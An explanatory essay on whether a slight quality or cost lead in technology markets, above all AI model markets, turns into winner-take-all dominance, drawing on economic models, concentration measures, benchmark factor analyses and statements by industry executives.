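# Does a small lead in a technology market become total dominance?

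## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Suppose two companies, A and B, each sell access to an AI model, a program that answers questions, drafts text and writes computer code. The two models cost the same. A's is slightly better, completing 92 of every 100 tasks customers give it, while B's completes 90. What share of sales does each company end up with?

Sales might follow quality and split almost evenly between A and B. A might instead get everything, since at the same price nobody has a reason to buy the worse model. Or A might get 60 percent and B 40, because some customers prefer the way B's model writes or already use B's other software. When one seller ends up with nearly all sales, economists call the outcome winner-take-all, or takeover for short. An edge is an advantage like A's that is small compared with the value of the product itself.

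The question comes up in any technology market, but the answer matters a good deal in AI. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* argues that the economic gains people expect from AI depend largely on whether new firms can enter and users can switch cheaply to something better. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, worry that if a few firms dominate AI, they will also steer future innovation.

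### Three claims that people run together

"The better seller wins" can mean that A takes most of the sales in the market where it has its edge, that A then keeps those sales for years, or that A's position there brings it other markets, where its product may be no better than anyone else's.

The difference between winning a market and keeping it is clearest in what economists call competition for the market. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) contrasts this with ordinary competition in the market, where sellers compete for each sale as it comes. In competition for the market, they compete for nearly all the customers at once, and the winner then has a period with few serious rivals. How long that period lasts is a separate question, and answering it takes years of sales figures, whereas a single month's figures can show that A leads. In the OECD brief, the critical issue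 is whether AI markets stay contestable in the long run, meaning that a rival with a better offer can still win customers from the leader.

Spreading into other markets needs an explanation of its own, because an edge in one product does not make the seller's next product any better. Microsoft is the usual example. As the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, recounts the case, Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems for IBM-compatible personal computers. It included its browser, Internet Explorer, with every copy of Windows that it sold to computer makers, and it made rival browsers technically difficult to use. Internet Explorer gained from the strength of Windows, whatever its own merits. (The court's finding was that Microsoft had illegally maintained its operating-system monopoly this way, so the case is about keeping a market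 as well as spreading from it.)

### What would count as a takeover

Total dominance can be defined as one seller earning at least 90 percent of the revenue in a named market for at least three years in a row. This definition is strict enough to test, while "nearly all sales in a market, for years" is too loose.

The 90 percent figure comes from US case law, where courts ask the somewhat different question of whether a firm has monopoly power, the long-term ability to raise prices or exclude competitors. According to the FTC, courts typically do not find monopoly power in a firm with less than half the sales of a product in a given area, and they look for a leading position that will last. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, withdrawn in 2009 but still useful as a survey of older rulings, quotes Judge Hand's benchmarks from a case against the aluminium maker Alcoa.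 Hand thought 90 percent of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 percent was doubtful, and 33 percent was certainly too little. A firm with 65 percent may well be able to raise prices, and a regulator may have good reason to act against it, but it falls short of the total dominance that people who fear a takeover predict.

The three-year minimum is more of a judgment call. It gives rivals time to release several new products and fail with them. Someone who prefers five years will count fewer takeovers.

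Defining takeover with numbers makes it possible for a prediction of takeover to turn out wrong. Suppose someone predicts that one company will have taken over the market for general-purpose AI models by 2030. The prediction fails if the largest seller has only 70 percent of revenue that year. It also fails if one company had 95 percent in 2028 and a different company has 95 percent in 2030. The withdrawn U.S. Department of Justice report describes this second pattern, a series of temporary monopolies in which competition remains strong over time, as the extreme case of a fast-changing industry.

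Two choices can still change the answer, so anyone making a prediction should settle them before looking at the figures. The first is how broadly to define the market. In a well-known Supreme Court case, du Pont made over 70 percent of US cellophane, but cellophane made up less than 20 percent of sales of flexible packaging. The Court chose the broader market, in which du Pont looked small. Critics answered that du Pont had already raised its price to the monopoly level, and that customers will consider almost any substitute if the price is high enough. The same problem arises with AI, where a company could dominate models for writing code but be a minor seller of AI models in general.

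The other choice is whether to measure market share by usage or by revenue. Sellers of AI models measure and price usage in tokens, which are small units of text. A seller that handled 80 percent of all tokens at a tenth of its rivals' price would earn only about 29 percent of the revenue. Revenue is the better guide to who dominates a market, but outsiders can sometimes get only token counts.

### Vertical and horizontal differences

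In the opening example, the models differed only in that A's completed more tasks. Economists call this a vertical difference, because every buyer would rank the two models the same way at equal prices. A difference is horizontal when some buyers rank the products one way and others the opposite way. Nilssen's *Product differentiation*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oslo, gives colour, taste and the location of a shop as examples. According to *Horizontal Product Differentiation*, an encyclopedia entry, products differ horizontally if each would still find some buyers when all are sold at the same price.

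AI models differ in both ways. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) covers large language models, the kind of AI model that produces text. It treats reasoning and coding ability as vertical differences, and tone, personality and writing style as horizontal ones. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI brought back its less capable predecessor, GPT-4o, because enough users still preferred the older model's style.

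A made-up example shows how the two kinds of difference work together. Suppose 100 customers each value A's extra accuracy at $2 a month. If prices are equal and nothing else differs, all 100 buy from A, and they would do so even if the accuracy were worth only two cents. Now suppose that 30 of them also like B's style enough to pay $5 a month for it. For those 30, B is ahead by $3, so they buy from B and A's share drops to 70 percent. A would lose the other 70 customers too if B cut its price by slightly more than $2 and A did nothing.

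The same vertical difference can also be worth more to some buyers than to others. A law firm and a schoolchild may agree on which model makes fewer mistakes, but only the law firm may be willing to pay extra for it.

### Costs, switching and networks

Whether B can afford that price cut depends on its costs. A fixed cost stays the same however much a company sells. The main one in AI is the cost of training a model. Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more request, which for a model is mostly computing time. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) point out in *Global giants in the AI supply chain* that AI takes large investment up front, and that the cost per unit can then fall as sales grow. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each batch of a million tokens costs another $1 to produce. A company that sells 500 million batches has an average cost of $3 per batch, while one that sells twice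 as many has an average cost of $2. Training costs are also largely sunk, meaning that a company cannot get most of the money back if it leaves the market.

A switching cost is what a buyer loses in money, time or habit by changing sellers. Klemperer's examples include the trouble of closing one bank account and opening another, the effort of learning new software, and the free flights that an airline gives only to passengers who keep flying with it.

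Multi-homing means buying from several rival sellers at once. Caoui describes the two extremes for AI as a user who picks the best model for each request and a user who commits to one company for everything. Aggregators, which let a customer reach many companies' models through a single connection, make the first behaviour easier. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) note in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that aggregators also lower switching costs.

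A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as when a popular type of computer attracts more software, which makes it more useful to its owners. Where network effects are strong, a market can tip, meaning that buyers choose the seller they expect to come out ahead, and their choices put it ahead.

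### Measuring concentration

Economists compare markets with different numbers of sellers using the concentration index (in full, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all sellers. *Measures of Concentration* credits the idea to O. C. Herfindahl, who used it to study the steel industry. Squaring gives large sellers extra weight. One seller with 50 percent of a market adds 2,500 points to the index, while five sellers with 10 percent each add 500 points in total.

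For three sellers with 50, 30 and 20 percent, the sum is

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

The index reaches its maximum, 10,000, when one seller has the whole market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of sellers, here 10,000 / 3,800, or about 2.6. This market has three sellers, but because their shares are unequal, it is as concentrated as a market shared equally by about 2.6 sellers.

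| Shares (percent) | Concentration index | Effective number of sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 20, 20 | 2,600 | 3.8 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 | 2.6 |
| 60, 40 | 5,200 | 1.9 |
| 90, 10 | 8,200 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.0 |

The first row is the worked example from the U.S. Department of Justice's explanatory page *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, which also gives the official thresholds. US agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that. By this standard, every row of the table is highly concentrated, including the one where no seller has more than 30 percent. Regulators set the thresholds low because they want to catch harm to competition early. A takeover as defined above requires an index of at least 8,100, the square of 90.

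The index doesn't depend on which company holds which share. Suppose A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market this year, and next year C has 50 while A and B have 30 and 20. The index is 3,800 in both years, even though A has lost the lead to C. Finding out whether a company keeps its market requires tracking that company's own share over time.

### The layers of the AI industry

The AI industry consists of several markets arranged in layers. At the bottom are the makers of chips, especially graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do thousands of calculations at once. Cloud computing companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud run these chips in data centres and rent out access to them. Some of these companies, along with others, train foundation models, which are large models that customers can adapt to many tasks. At the top are the applications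 people use, such as the chatbot ChatGPT or the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Gambacorta and Shreeti also count training data as a separate layer between cloud computing and models.

A lead of a given size could become dominance in one layer and leave the others divided among several firms, because the layers work differently. The OECD brief lists long development times and learning by doing as factors in chips, and heavy capital spending and user inertia in cloud computing. It lists high fixed and sunk costs for models, and for applications, network effects and deals that make one product the default.

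A layer can contain several markets. Demirer and colleagues separate the companies that create models from the inference providers, which run models on their own computers and charge for the output. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so many providers can compete to sell its output. Its creator could have the best model in the world but collect only a small part of the revenue from its use.

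Companies also operate across layers, which provides the most direct test in AI of the claim that a lead spreads to other markets. Frost and colleagues observe that the largest American and Chinese technology firms work in most or all of the layers, and that they can bundle products and move into a neighbouring layer faster than their rivals. A company with a strong cloud business could therefore win customers for its AI model even if the model was no better than competing ones.

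## The case that a slight lead takes everything

The oldest argument for takeover is about price. In an 1838 book, the French economist Augustin Cournot analysed two merchants who sell identical products. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected in an 1883 review that, whatever price the two started from, either could cut it and "attract the totality of the business to himself". The biologist Garrett Hardin quotes the passage in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960) as an early glimpse of a principle he thought applied to both species and firms.

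Economists now call this Bertrand competition, though Magnan de Bornier (1992) argues in *Cournot-Bertrand Debate* that Bertrand's reasoning was unclear and that later economists built most of the model.

### An edge of two cents

Suppose A and B sell the same product, A's cost is $0.98 a unit, B's is $1.00, and buyers care only about price. Both start at $1.10 and split the market. B can cut to $1.09, take all of A's customers and earn almost twice as much as before. A then cuts to $1.08, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $1.00. B has to stop there, because at any lower price it would lose money on every unit. A can still make a profit just below $1.00, so it charges slightly less than that and, with a cost advantage of only 2 percent, makes every sale.

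"A sliver less" raises a small mathematical problem, because for any price below $1.00 there is a slightly higher one, also below $1.00, that A would prefer. Blume (2003), in *Bertrand without fudge*, avoids this with an equilibrium in which A charges exactly $1.00 and B picks its price at random from a narrow range that starts at $1.00. B's price is then higher with probability 1, so A makes all the sales. A has no reason to charge more, because it would too often lose the whole market to B. Demuynck, Herings and colleagues (2019), in *Bertrand competition with asymmetric costs*, use a different notion of stability. With the costs above, their formula puts A's price between about $0.99 and $1.00.

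However, A earns only about $20,000 on sales of a million units, from revenue of nearly $1 million, and it can't raise its price because B would immediately return to the market. If this lasted three years, the market would pass the 90 percent test for takeover, yet customers would pay no more than if two sellers with B's costs were competing.

An edge in quality works the same way. The customers in the earlier example value A's extra accuracy at $2 a month. If they have no preference for B's style and the two models cost the same to run, A can charge almost $2 more than B and keep them all. A can match every price cut B makes and still be charging more than its own cost when B has no room left to cut.

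The model leaves out fixed costs, and adding them makes B's position worse. B would sell nothing and have no way to recover what it had spent on training, so it would probably leave the market. (Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that fixed costs on the scale of AI's push the market toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than two.)

### When one performer can serve everyone

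In Bertrand's market, A can supply any number of buyers at the same unit cost, but many sellers can't. The best surgeon in a city can operate on only a few people a day, which leaves plenty of patients for the second best. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen modeled what happens as that limit disappears, using the term "superstars".

The model's first main assumption is that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, so an evening with two mediocre singers doesn't make up for missing a great one. The second is that a performer can reach a larger audience at little extra cost, as a singer does by making a recording.

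Rosen's buyers pay for a performance in two ways. They buy the ticket, and they also give up something that doesn't depend on quality, such as their evening. Let z be a performer's quality, s the value of the evening, and v the going price of one unit of quality. Two performers are equally good value when the ticket price plus s is in proportion to quality, so a performer of quality z can charge

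p = vz − s.

Suppose v is $1, s is $80, and A and B have qualities of 92 and 90. A can charge $12 and B $10, so a quality lead of about 2 percent lets A charge 20 percent more. The higher price also makes it worthwhile for A to serve more customers. If the cost of serving one more customer starts at zero and rises by $1 for every thousand served, A can profitably serve 12,000 people and B 10,000. A then earns $144,000 and B $100,000, so A gets 59 percent of their combined revenue.

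That is still far from a takeover. But suppose recordings make each additional listener much cheaper to reach. Both performers expand, and the extra supply pushes down v. When v falls to $0.89, A can still charge $1.88, while B can charge only $0.10. If each again expands until the cost of serving the last customer equals the price, A earns more than 99 percent of the revenue. If v falls to $0.88, nobody would give up an evening for B even if the ticket were free.

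For an AI model, s would include the time a customer spends writing requests and checking the answers. The result weakens in markets where serving more people soon becomes expensive, because A would turn customers away and they would go to B.

Robert Frank and Philip Cook, economists at Cornell and Duke, extended Rosen's idea to whole markets. Their 1995 book, *The Winner-Take-All Society*, describes markets in which small differences in performance lead to enormous differences in reward. They argue that this happens because some markets pay according to rank. In *Falling Behind*, his 2007 testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Frank contrasts this with piecework, where someone who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns 1 percent more than a colleague who assembles 100. A farmer's income likewise depends on how much wheat the farm produces, whatever the neighbours grow,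 whereas a software developer's income depends largely on whether other programs are better.

Frank's example from technology is income tax software. Scores of programs, perhaps hundreds, competed. Once buyers agreed on which was the most comprehensive and easiest to use, the lower-ranked programs quickly disappeared. The winner, TurboTax, "may have been only slightly better than its nearest rivals".

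Opera shows how cheap copying helps a slight lead take most of a market. In *It's a winner-take-all market*, Frank recalls that Iowa alone once had more than 1,500 opera houses, and that thousands of sopranos made a modest living from live performance. A disc of the best soprano costs no more to press than one of her understudy, so most listeners buy the best, and singers who are almost as good struggle to get by.

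Frank and Cook think that more and more markets work like this. Frank gives two reasons in an essay for The American Prospect. Cheaper communication and transport let the best sellers reach more buyers, and looser rules and customs let employers bid openly for the best people. A firm that made the best tyre in northern Ohio could once count on its regional market, but buyers now choose among a handful of the best producers in the world.

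Most of Frank and Cook's examples have several winners. In tennis, the top ten players attract most of the television and endorsement money. Frank concedes that new technology can also help sellers further down the ranking. Computerised typesetting, for example, made it practical to publish niche books in small print runs. TurboTax comes closest to a single winner, but Frank does not measure how much better it was, and he hedges his claim with "may have been". The example shows how a slight lead could take a software market, but it is weak evidence that one did.

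### Small differences in growth

Another argument starts with two sides that are exactly level and assumes only that one of them grows slightly faster. Let A and B each have half the market, and let A's sales grow by a factor 1 percent larger than B's in every period. After t periods A's sales are 1.01ᵗ times B's, and A's share is

1.01ᵗ / (1 + 1.01ᵗ).

A leads by 99 to 1 when 1.01ᵗ = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.01, or about 462 periods. The size of the edge affects how long this takes but not the outcome.

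| A's extra growth per period | Periods until A has 90 percent | Periods until A has 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 2,198 | 4,597 |
| 1 percent | 221 | 462 |
| 10 percent | 23 | 48 |

Hardin made the same argument about species, which he summarized as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". If two populations that don't interbreed live in the same place and in exactly the same way, and one multiplies "even the least bit faster", the other will eventually die out. Hardin added that no two things in the real world are precisely equal, so one population will always multiply faster.

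Hardin imagines a bank with two depositors. It pays one 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, the bank takes $1 million from them, in proportion to what each holds. The cap stands for the limited food and shelter in any habitat. In time, the depositor with the higher rate has all the money.

Hardin thought businesses already understood this. He wrote that any competitor knows unrestrained competition ends with one victor, and a monopoly then uses its power to protect and extend itself. A firm that doubts it will win can form a cartel, lobby for protective laws or sell a slightly different product.

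The evidence from biology supports only part of the argument. For more than a decade Thomas Park and collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. In every experiment one species died out, but not always the same one, even when the researchers held conditions as constant as they could. These results fit the prediction of a single survivor, but they give less support to the idea that one can predict the winner from a small initial edge.

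Hardin also accepted that no observation could refute the principle by itself. When two similar species coexist, a believer concludes that they must differ in some way nobody has noticed yet. The principle has the same weakness when applied to markets, because if two AI companies both survive for decades, a believer can always say that they were selling slightly different things.

A small edge can also take a long time to produce dominance. If Hardin's bank pays interest once a year, the favoured depositor needs about 47,000 years to get 99 percent of the money. A software company doesn't have that long, though evolution does. With a 1 percent edge, 462 periods is about nine years if a period is a week and 115 years if it is a quarter. A has to keep its edge the whole time.

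A lead compounds only if being ahead helps a company improve faster. Its profits might pay for more research, or, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, its AI might improve itself. A better product alone doesn't guarantee faster growth in every period. If A's model is 2 percent more accurate than B's this year and next year, A's lead hasn't grown.

### The argument applied to AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put a version of this argument to investors in 2023. In a pitch deck obtained by the technology news site TechCrunch, it predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), which summarised TechCrunch's story, Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and enter a dozen major industries.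 It planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times more powerful than any then available, which it described as an algorithm for "AI self-teaching".

The wording leaves room for several outcomes. "Companies" is plural, so the prediction could come true with two or three leaders, without any one of them taking over the market. "Anyone" might mean every rival or only newcomers. Newcomers would have reason to hesitate. A company could spend $10 billion to match the leaders, then be left with the third-best model and few customers if they cut their prices or released a better model they had been holding back. Anthropic was also asking investors for money, which gave it a motive to say that early spending would decide the outcome.

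In December 2026, the investment writer Igor Pejic argued in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that the field had already narrowed to Anthropic and Google. He reasons that an advantage in capital compounds, because cash often translates directly into model quality in frontier AI, so the companies with the best access to capital build the best models. Anthropic raised $107 billion through its initial public offering (IPO) and a concurrent private placement.

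OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would find that hard to copy. By Pejic's figures, its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion to Anthropic's $17 billion, and its operating loss was 24 times as large as Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable. Investors would therefore want a heavy discount on OpenAI's shares. Selling at that discount would leave OpenAI with less to spend on its next models, and it would fall further behind. Google can keep competing because it owns its chips, its cloud business and its consumer products, which all help pay for better models.

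If Pejic is right, the market still ends up with two winners. An equal split between them would give a concentration index of 5,000, well short of the 8,100 that a takeover requires. Anthropic's revenue was also 70 percent higher than OpenAI's, which is not a slight lead. According to the article, Anthropic gets 55 percent of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, while ChatGPT still dominates among consumers, though its lead is shrinking. Pejic gives a reason why a company that falls behind in funding may stay behind, which is the part of the takeover case that Bertrand's and Rosen's models leave out.

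### The four premises

For a slight lead to become a takeover, four things have to be true of the market:

1. Buyers agree on what is better. Bertrand's buyers look only at price, Rosen's rank every performer on one scale of quality, and Frank's taxpayers reached a consensus about software.
2. Buyers switch easily. An edge worth two cents wins over B's customers only if their switching costs are below two cents.
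3. The leader can serve them all. If A has enough computing power for only 60 percent of demand, the other 40 percent will buy from B, however much they would have preferred A.
4. The lead lasts or grows. B has to remain behind through one product release after another, for three years at the least.

The second and fourth premises are in tension. Customers who would switch to A for two cents would switch to B just as readily if B's product became better. Anyone who uses easy switching to explain how A wins the market must also explain why B never gets ahead, or why switching becomes difficult once A has won.

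## The case that many dimensions of competition keep markets divided

Critics of this view reject the first of those premises. Buyers want different things, so a seller slightly ahead in one respect is often behind in another that matters more to some buyers. People predicted takeovers long before AI. Robin Hanson (2019), in *How lumpy AI services?*, recalls that Marx and Engels expected each industry to have one main monopolist, and the monopolists to merge into a few giant firms. Most industries still have several sellers, and economists have been explaining why since at least the 1930s.

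### Products as bundles of characteristics

The Harvard economist Edward Chamberlin published *The Theory of Monopolistic Competition* in 1933. Economists at the time mostly studied either a single monopolist or many sellers of identical goods, and Chamberlin thought nearly all real sellers were in between. A product is differentiated if buyers have any reason to prefer one seller's version. The reason might be quality, a brand name, a convenient location or a polite shopkeeper, and it might even be imaginary. Each seller then has a small monopoly over its own version, limited by how readily its customers would accept a substitute.

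In Chamberlin's market, a slightly lower price from A therefore takes only those of B's customers who were close to indifferent, whereas in Bertrand's it took all of them. B can charge the rest more than its marginal cost and put the difference toward its fixed costs. If the existing sellers make large profits, new ones enter with their own versions until the extra profit is gone. The market ends up with many sellers, each earning just enough to stay.

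Kelvin Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966) gives a more precise account of what buyers are choosing between. In Lancaster's model, people want the characteristics that products contain, and each product is a bundle with its own proportions. Suppose that a dollar spent on each of three AI models buys these amounts of two characteristics:

| Model | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
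| A | 9 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

A programmer will probably choose A and a novelist B. Which of the two is better depends on how much each characteristic is worth to the buyer. A buyer who spends 50 cents on each of them gets 6.5 of both characteristics, which is more than C offers, even though neither A nor B alone beats C on both. C therefore has to cut its price by about 8 percent to win buyers who can mix A and B. Multi-homing thus helps specialized products like A and B and hurts all-round products like C.

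A fourth model that offered 3 of each would sell nothing at the same price. Adding six more characteristics wouldn't help if it was behind on those too. It would find buyers only if its costs were low enough for it to charge about 46 cents for every dollar the others charge.

Lancaster's model explains why A and B can both survive, but their market shares depend on how tastes are spread among buyers. Harold Hotelling's 1929 model, discussed in the next section, gives a formula for those shares.

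### Hanson's list of factors

In a 2008 blog post called "Friendliness Factors", Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, imagined several firms competing to make the next generation of some product, such as a lawnmower or a phone. He asked how much better the best would be than the second best, the average or the worst. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post, whose title borrows Yudkowsky's term for an AI with benevolent goals. Hanson reasoned that if one competitor is going to dominate all the others, the others have to worry about how friendly it will be.

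The post has fifteen factors, which fall into four groups:

| Effect | Factors |
|---|---|
| Widen the gap between the best and the rest | unequal resources; cumulative advantage; prizes that are cheap to grab and defend; long or expensive effort before anyone is judged; lumpy design; legal barriers to sharing |
| Narrow the gap | firms that need inputs from each other; leaks of information; shared standards; antitrust action |
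| Work both ways | the number of competitors; deals to share the winnings |
| Determine what a gap does to sales | niche density; buyers' sensitivity to quality; network effects |

Niche density is the factor closest to Chamberlin and Lancaster. When each competitor can adapt to a different niche, all of them may survive.

A design is lumpy when its quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Suppose two firms can each score up to 100 points. If the whole score depends on one choice, and each firm has a 50 percent chance of getting it right, one firm beats the other by 100 to 0 half the time. If the score depends on 100 separate choices worth one point each, each with the same odds, the gap is 14 points or less about 96 percent of the time.

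Hanson thinks most tools belong to the second kind. His example is Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart planned to build tools that would help the team build better tools. The team had a long head start on some of the century's most important ideas, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

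Cumulative advantage, the extent to which past wins help a competitor win again, by contrast favors a single winner. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on Hanson's list, but he put most weight on this one and two he added: how differently the competitors are designed, and "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. They therefore agree about what produces a runaway winner but disagree about how strong each factor is in AI.

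History supports both views in part. Hanson notes that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, leaving a single winner. Farming and industry produced much less unequal results, mainly, he thinks, because information leaked more easily between competitors. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he also thinks AI is unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning. In the same conversation he put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks far too slow. His point about lumpiness doesn't depend on that date, but he did underestimate the technology.

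### The counting argument

The idea that nobody wins on every count can be put as simple arithmetic. Suppose four equally good companies compete on eight dimensions, such as accuracy, price, speed, coding, style, privacy, reliability and fit with the customer's other software. If the dimensions are independent, each company has a 1 in 4 chance of leading on any one of them. A particular company leads on all eight with probability (1/4)⁸, or 1 in 65,536. Any of the four could be the one that does it, so the chance of a clean sweep is

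4 × (1/4)⁸ = 1/16,384.

There is also a 62 percent chance that every company leads on at least one dimension.

The arithmetic is right, but a company can take the whole market without leading on all eight dimensions. If all buyers weigh the dimensions in the same way, each product has a single total score, and at equal prices everyone buys the product with the highest total, even if it leads on only two or three dimensions. Having many dimensions therefore protects rivals only if buyers weigh them differently.

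The calculation also depends heavily on the dimensions being independent. If the eight dimensions were two underlying abilities, each measured four times, the chance of a clean sweep among four companies would be 1 in 4. If there were only one ability, a sweep would be certain.

Partial correlation between dimensions also makes a sweep much more likely. If two equal companies compete on eight independent dimensions, the chance that one of them wins all eight is 1 in 128. Now suppose that each score combines a company's general ability with something specific to that dimension, and that both follow a bell curve. If general ability accounts for half the variation in scores, the chance of a sweep rises to about 22 percent. If it accounts for three quarters, the chance is about 44 percent.

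### Do AI abilities rise together?

Researchers find that a single factor explains close to three quarters of the variation in AI models' test scores. They use factor analysis, a family of methods for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, behind many correlated scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, and reports a figure of 75 percent. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent, and finds that at most three factors are larger than chance would produce.

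Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index predicts a model's results on the individual benchmarks well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a related method and finds a general component that accounts for about half the variation in scores. Every benchmark contributes positively to that component.

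Across more than a dozen benchmarks, Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks on the same subject and 0.68 for benchmarks on different subjects. These figures overstate how closely the abilities of current rivals move together, because some of the data run from 2019 to 2025. A 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything, which raises the correlations even though customers aren't choosing between the two.

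Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tries to correct for the steady improvement of models over time. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, one component explained 90 percent of the variation, and 77 percent once he removed that trend, so general ability isn't just newer models being better. A similar analysis of four benchmarks, covering only four models released from September 2024 on, gives 64 percent. This might mean that models are becoming more specialised, but four models are far too few to establish a decline.

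Much of the variation that the common factor doesn't explain seems to reflect what companies choose to work on. Epoch AI's second component is barely distinguishable from noise, but models score high on it if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the component's name, "Claudiness".

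Krakauer also finds evidence of trade-offs between abilities, but it is weaker than it sounds. After he removes the general component, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks turn negative, and the average correlation is −0.24. The five benchmarks count almost equally toward the general component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, which makes the average correlation between five benchmarks about −0.25 even if no ability comes at the expense of another.

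*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a trade-off, based on more than 4,000 openly available models and six benchmarks. It also finds a strong general factor, which grows with model size. With that factor and model size held constant, models tuned to follow instructions did much better at following instructions and worse at "soft reasoning", meaning multi-step reasoning about stories. The gain was highly consistent across the paper's analyses, and the loss much less so.

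Their results also cast doubt on whether buyers can tell who is slightly ahead. When the researchers re-ranked the models by estimated general ability, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed there, although about 90 percent of models in the top tenth kept their place in that group. A leaderboard can identify a group of strong models but is a poor guide to which is best.

For the market, the gaps between the leading rivals matter more than a general factor estimated from thousands of models, most of which nobody would consider buying. In March 2026 those gaps were small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On the usual scale for such ratings, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that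 voters prefer its answer about 53 times in 100. The report concludes that competition is shifting toward cost, reliability and performance in particular fields.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what buyers care about. A general factor in test scores does not show whether the most capable model is also the cheapest, the fastest or one that a hospital can run on its own computers.

### When being best at one thing costs something elsewhere

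Buyers' different tastes keep several sellers in business only if one seller can't satisfy them all. If A could match B's writing without losing any coding skill, it would score 9 on both and B's customers would leave. The case for divided markets therefore depends on trade-offs as well as varied buyers.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer that improves it gets better at every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers raise them all because customers want them all. A small company could specialize in a contingent world by putting its whole budget into one ability, but a rich company could still pay for every ability at once. It would have to choose among them only if it ran short of money, data or computing power.

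A weakness can shrink, as Claude's did in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the pattern in its title across most generations of the model. But two later versions, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, scored within one point of their general level in mathematics while staying unusually strong in software.

Some trade-offs are harder to escape. A larger model generally costs more to run and answers more slowly than a smaller one of the same design, but the leader can sell both and fill two niches itself. The most durable differences are those no single company can combine. An American company can't also be a European one, and a company that keeps its model's parameters secret can't also let customers download them.

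### What two chief executives expect

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, named another difference of this kind in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Satya Nadella* (2025). When Microsoft entered cloud computing, investors told him that Amazon had already won. He disagreed, because he had learned from selling to companies that "the buyers will not tolerate winner-take-all". Corporate customers want several suppliers. The leader can't improve on this dimension, because even a better model wouldn't make it an alternative to itself.

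Nadella expects the same with AI models, and expects open-source models to limit what the owners of closed ones can do. He made an exception for consumer markets, where buyers have no purchasing department to insist on a second supplier. He said these markets can sometimes have a single winner, and gave ChatGPT as an example of an early lead that became a strong position.

According to *Dario Amodei*, a summary of Patel's February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei compared the economics of AI to those of cloud computing, with three or four companies, high barriers to entry and positive profit margins. He thought margins should be better in AI because its models differ from one another more than cloud services do. The summary calls this a Cournot equilibrium. In Cournot's model, sellers decide how much to produce rather than what price to charge, and a slightly cheaper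 seller gets a somewhat larger share instead of the whole market.

Both men have a stake in the answer. Microsoft rents out computing power for many companies' models and would suffer if one developer could dictate terms. The head of a leading AI company has reason to tell regulators and investors that the industry will be competitive and profitable. Neither predicts a market with many competitors, and four equal sellers would give a concentration index of 2,500, which US agencies count as highly concentrated.

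Nadella gave Patel a second interview, also titled *Satya Nadella*, in November 2025. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst who also took part, said that Microsoft's share of the market for AI coding assistants had fallen from well above 50 percent to below 25 percent in a year. Nadella answered that a smaller share of a much larger market was still good business, and that there could be several winners. He compared AI models to databases, where customers use different types for different purposes.

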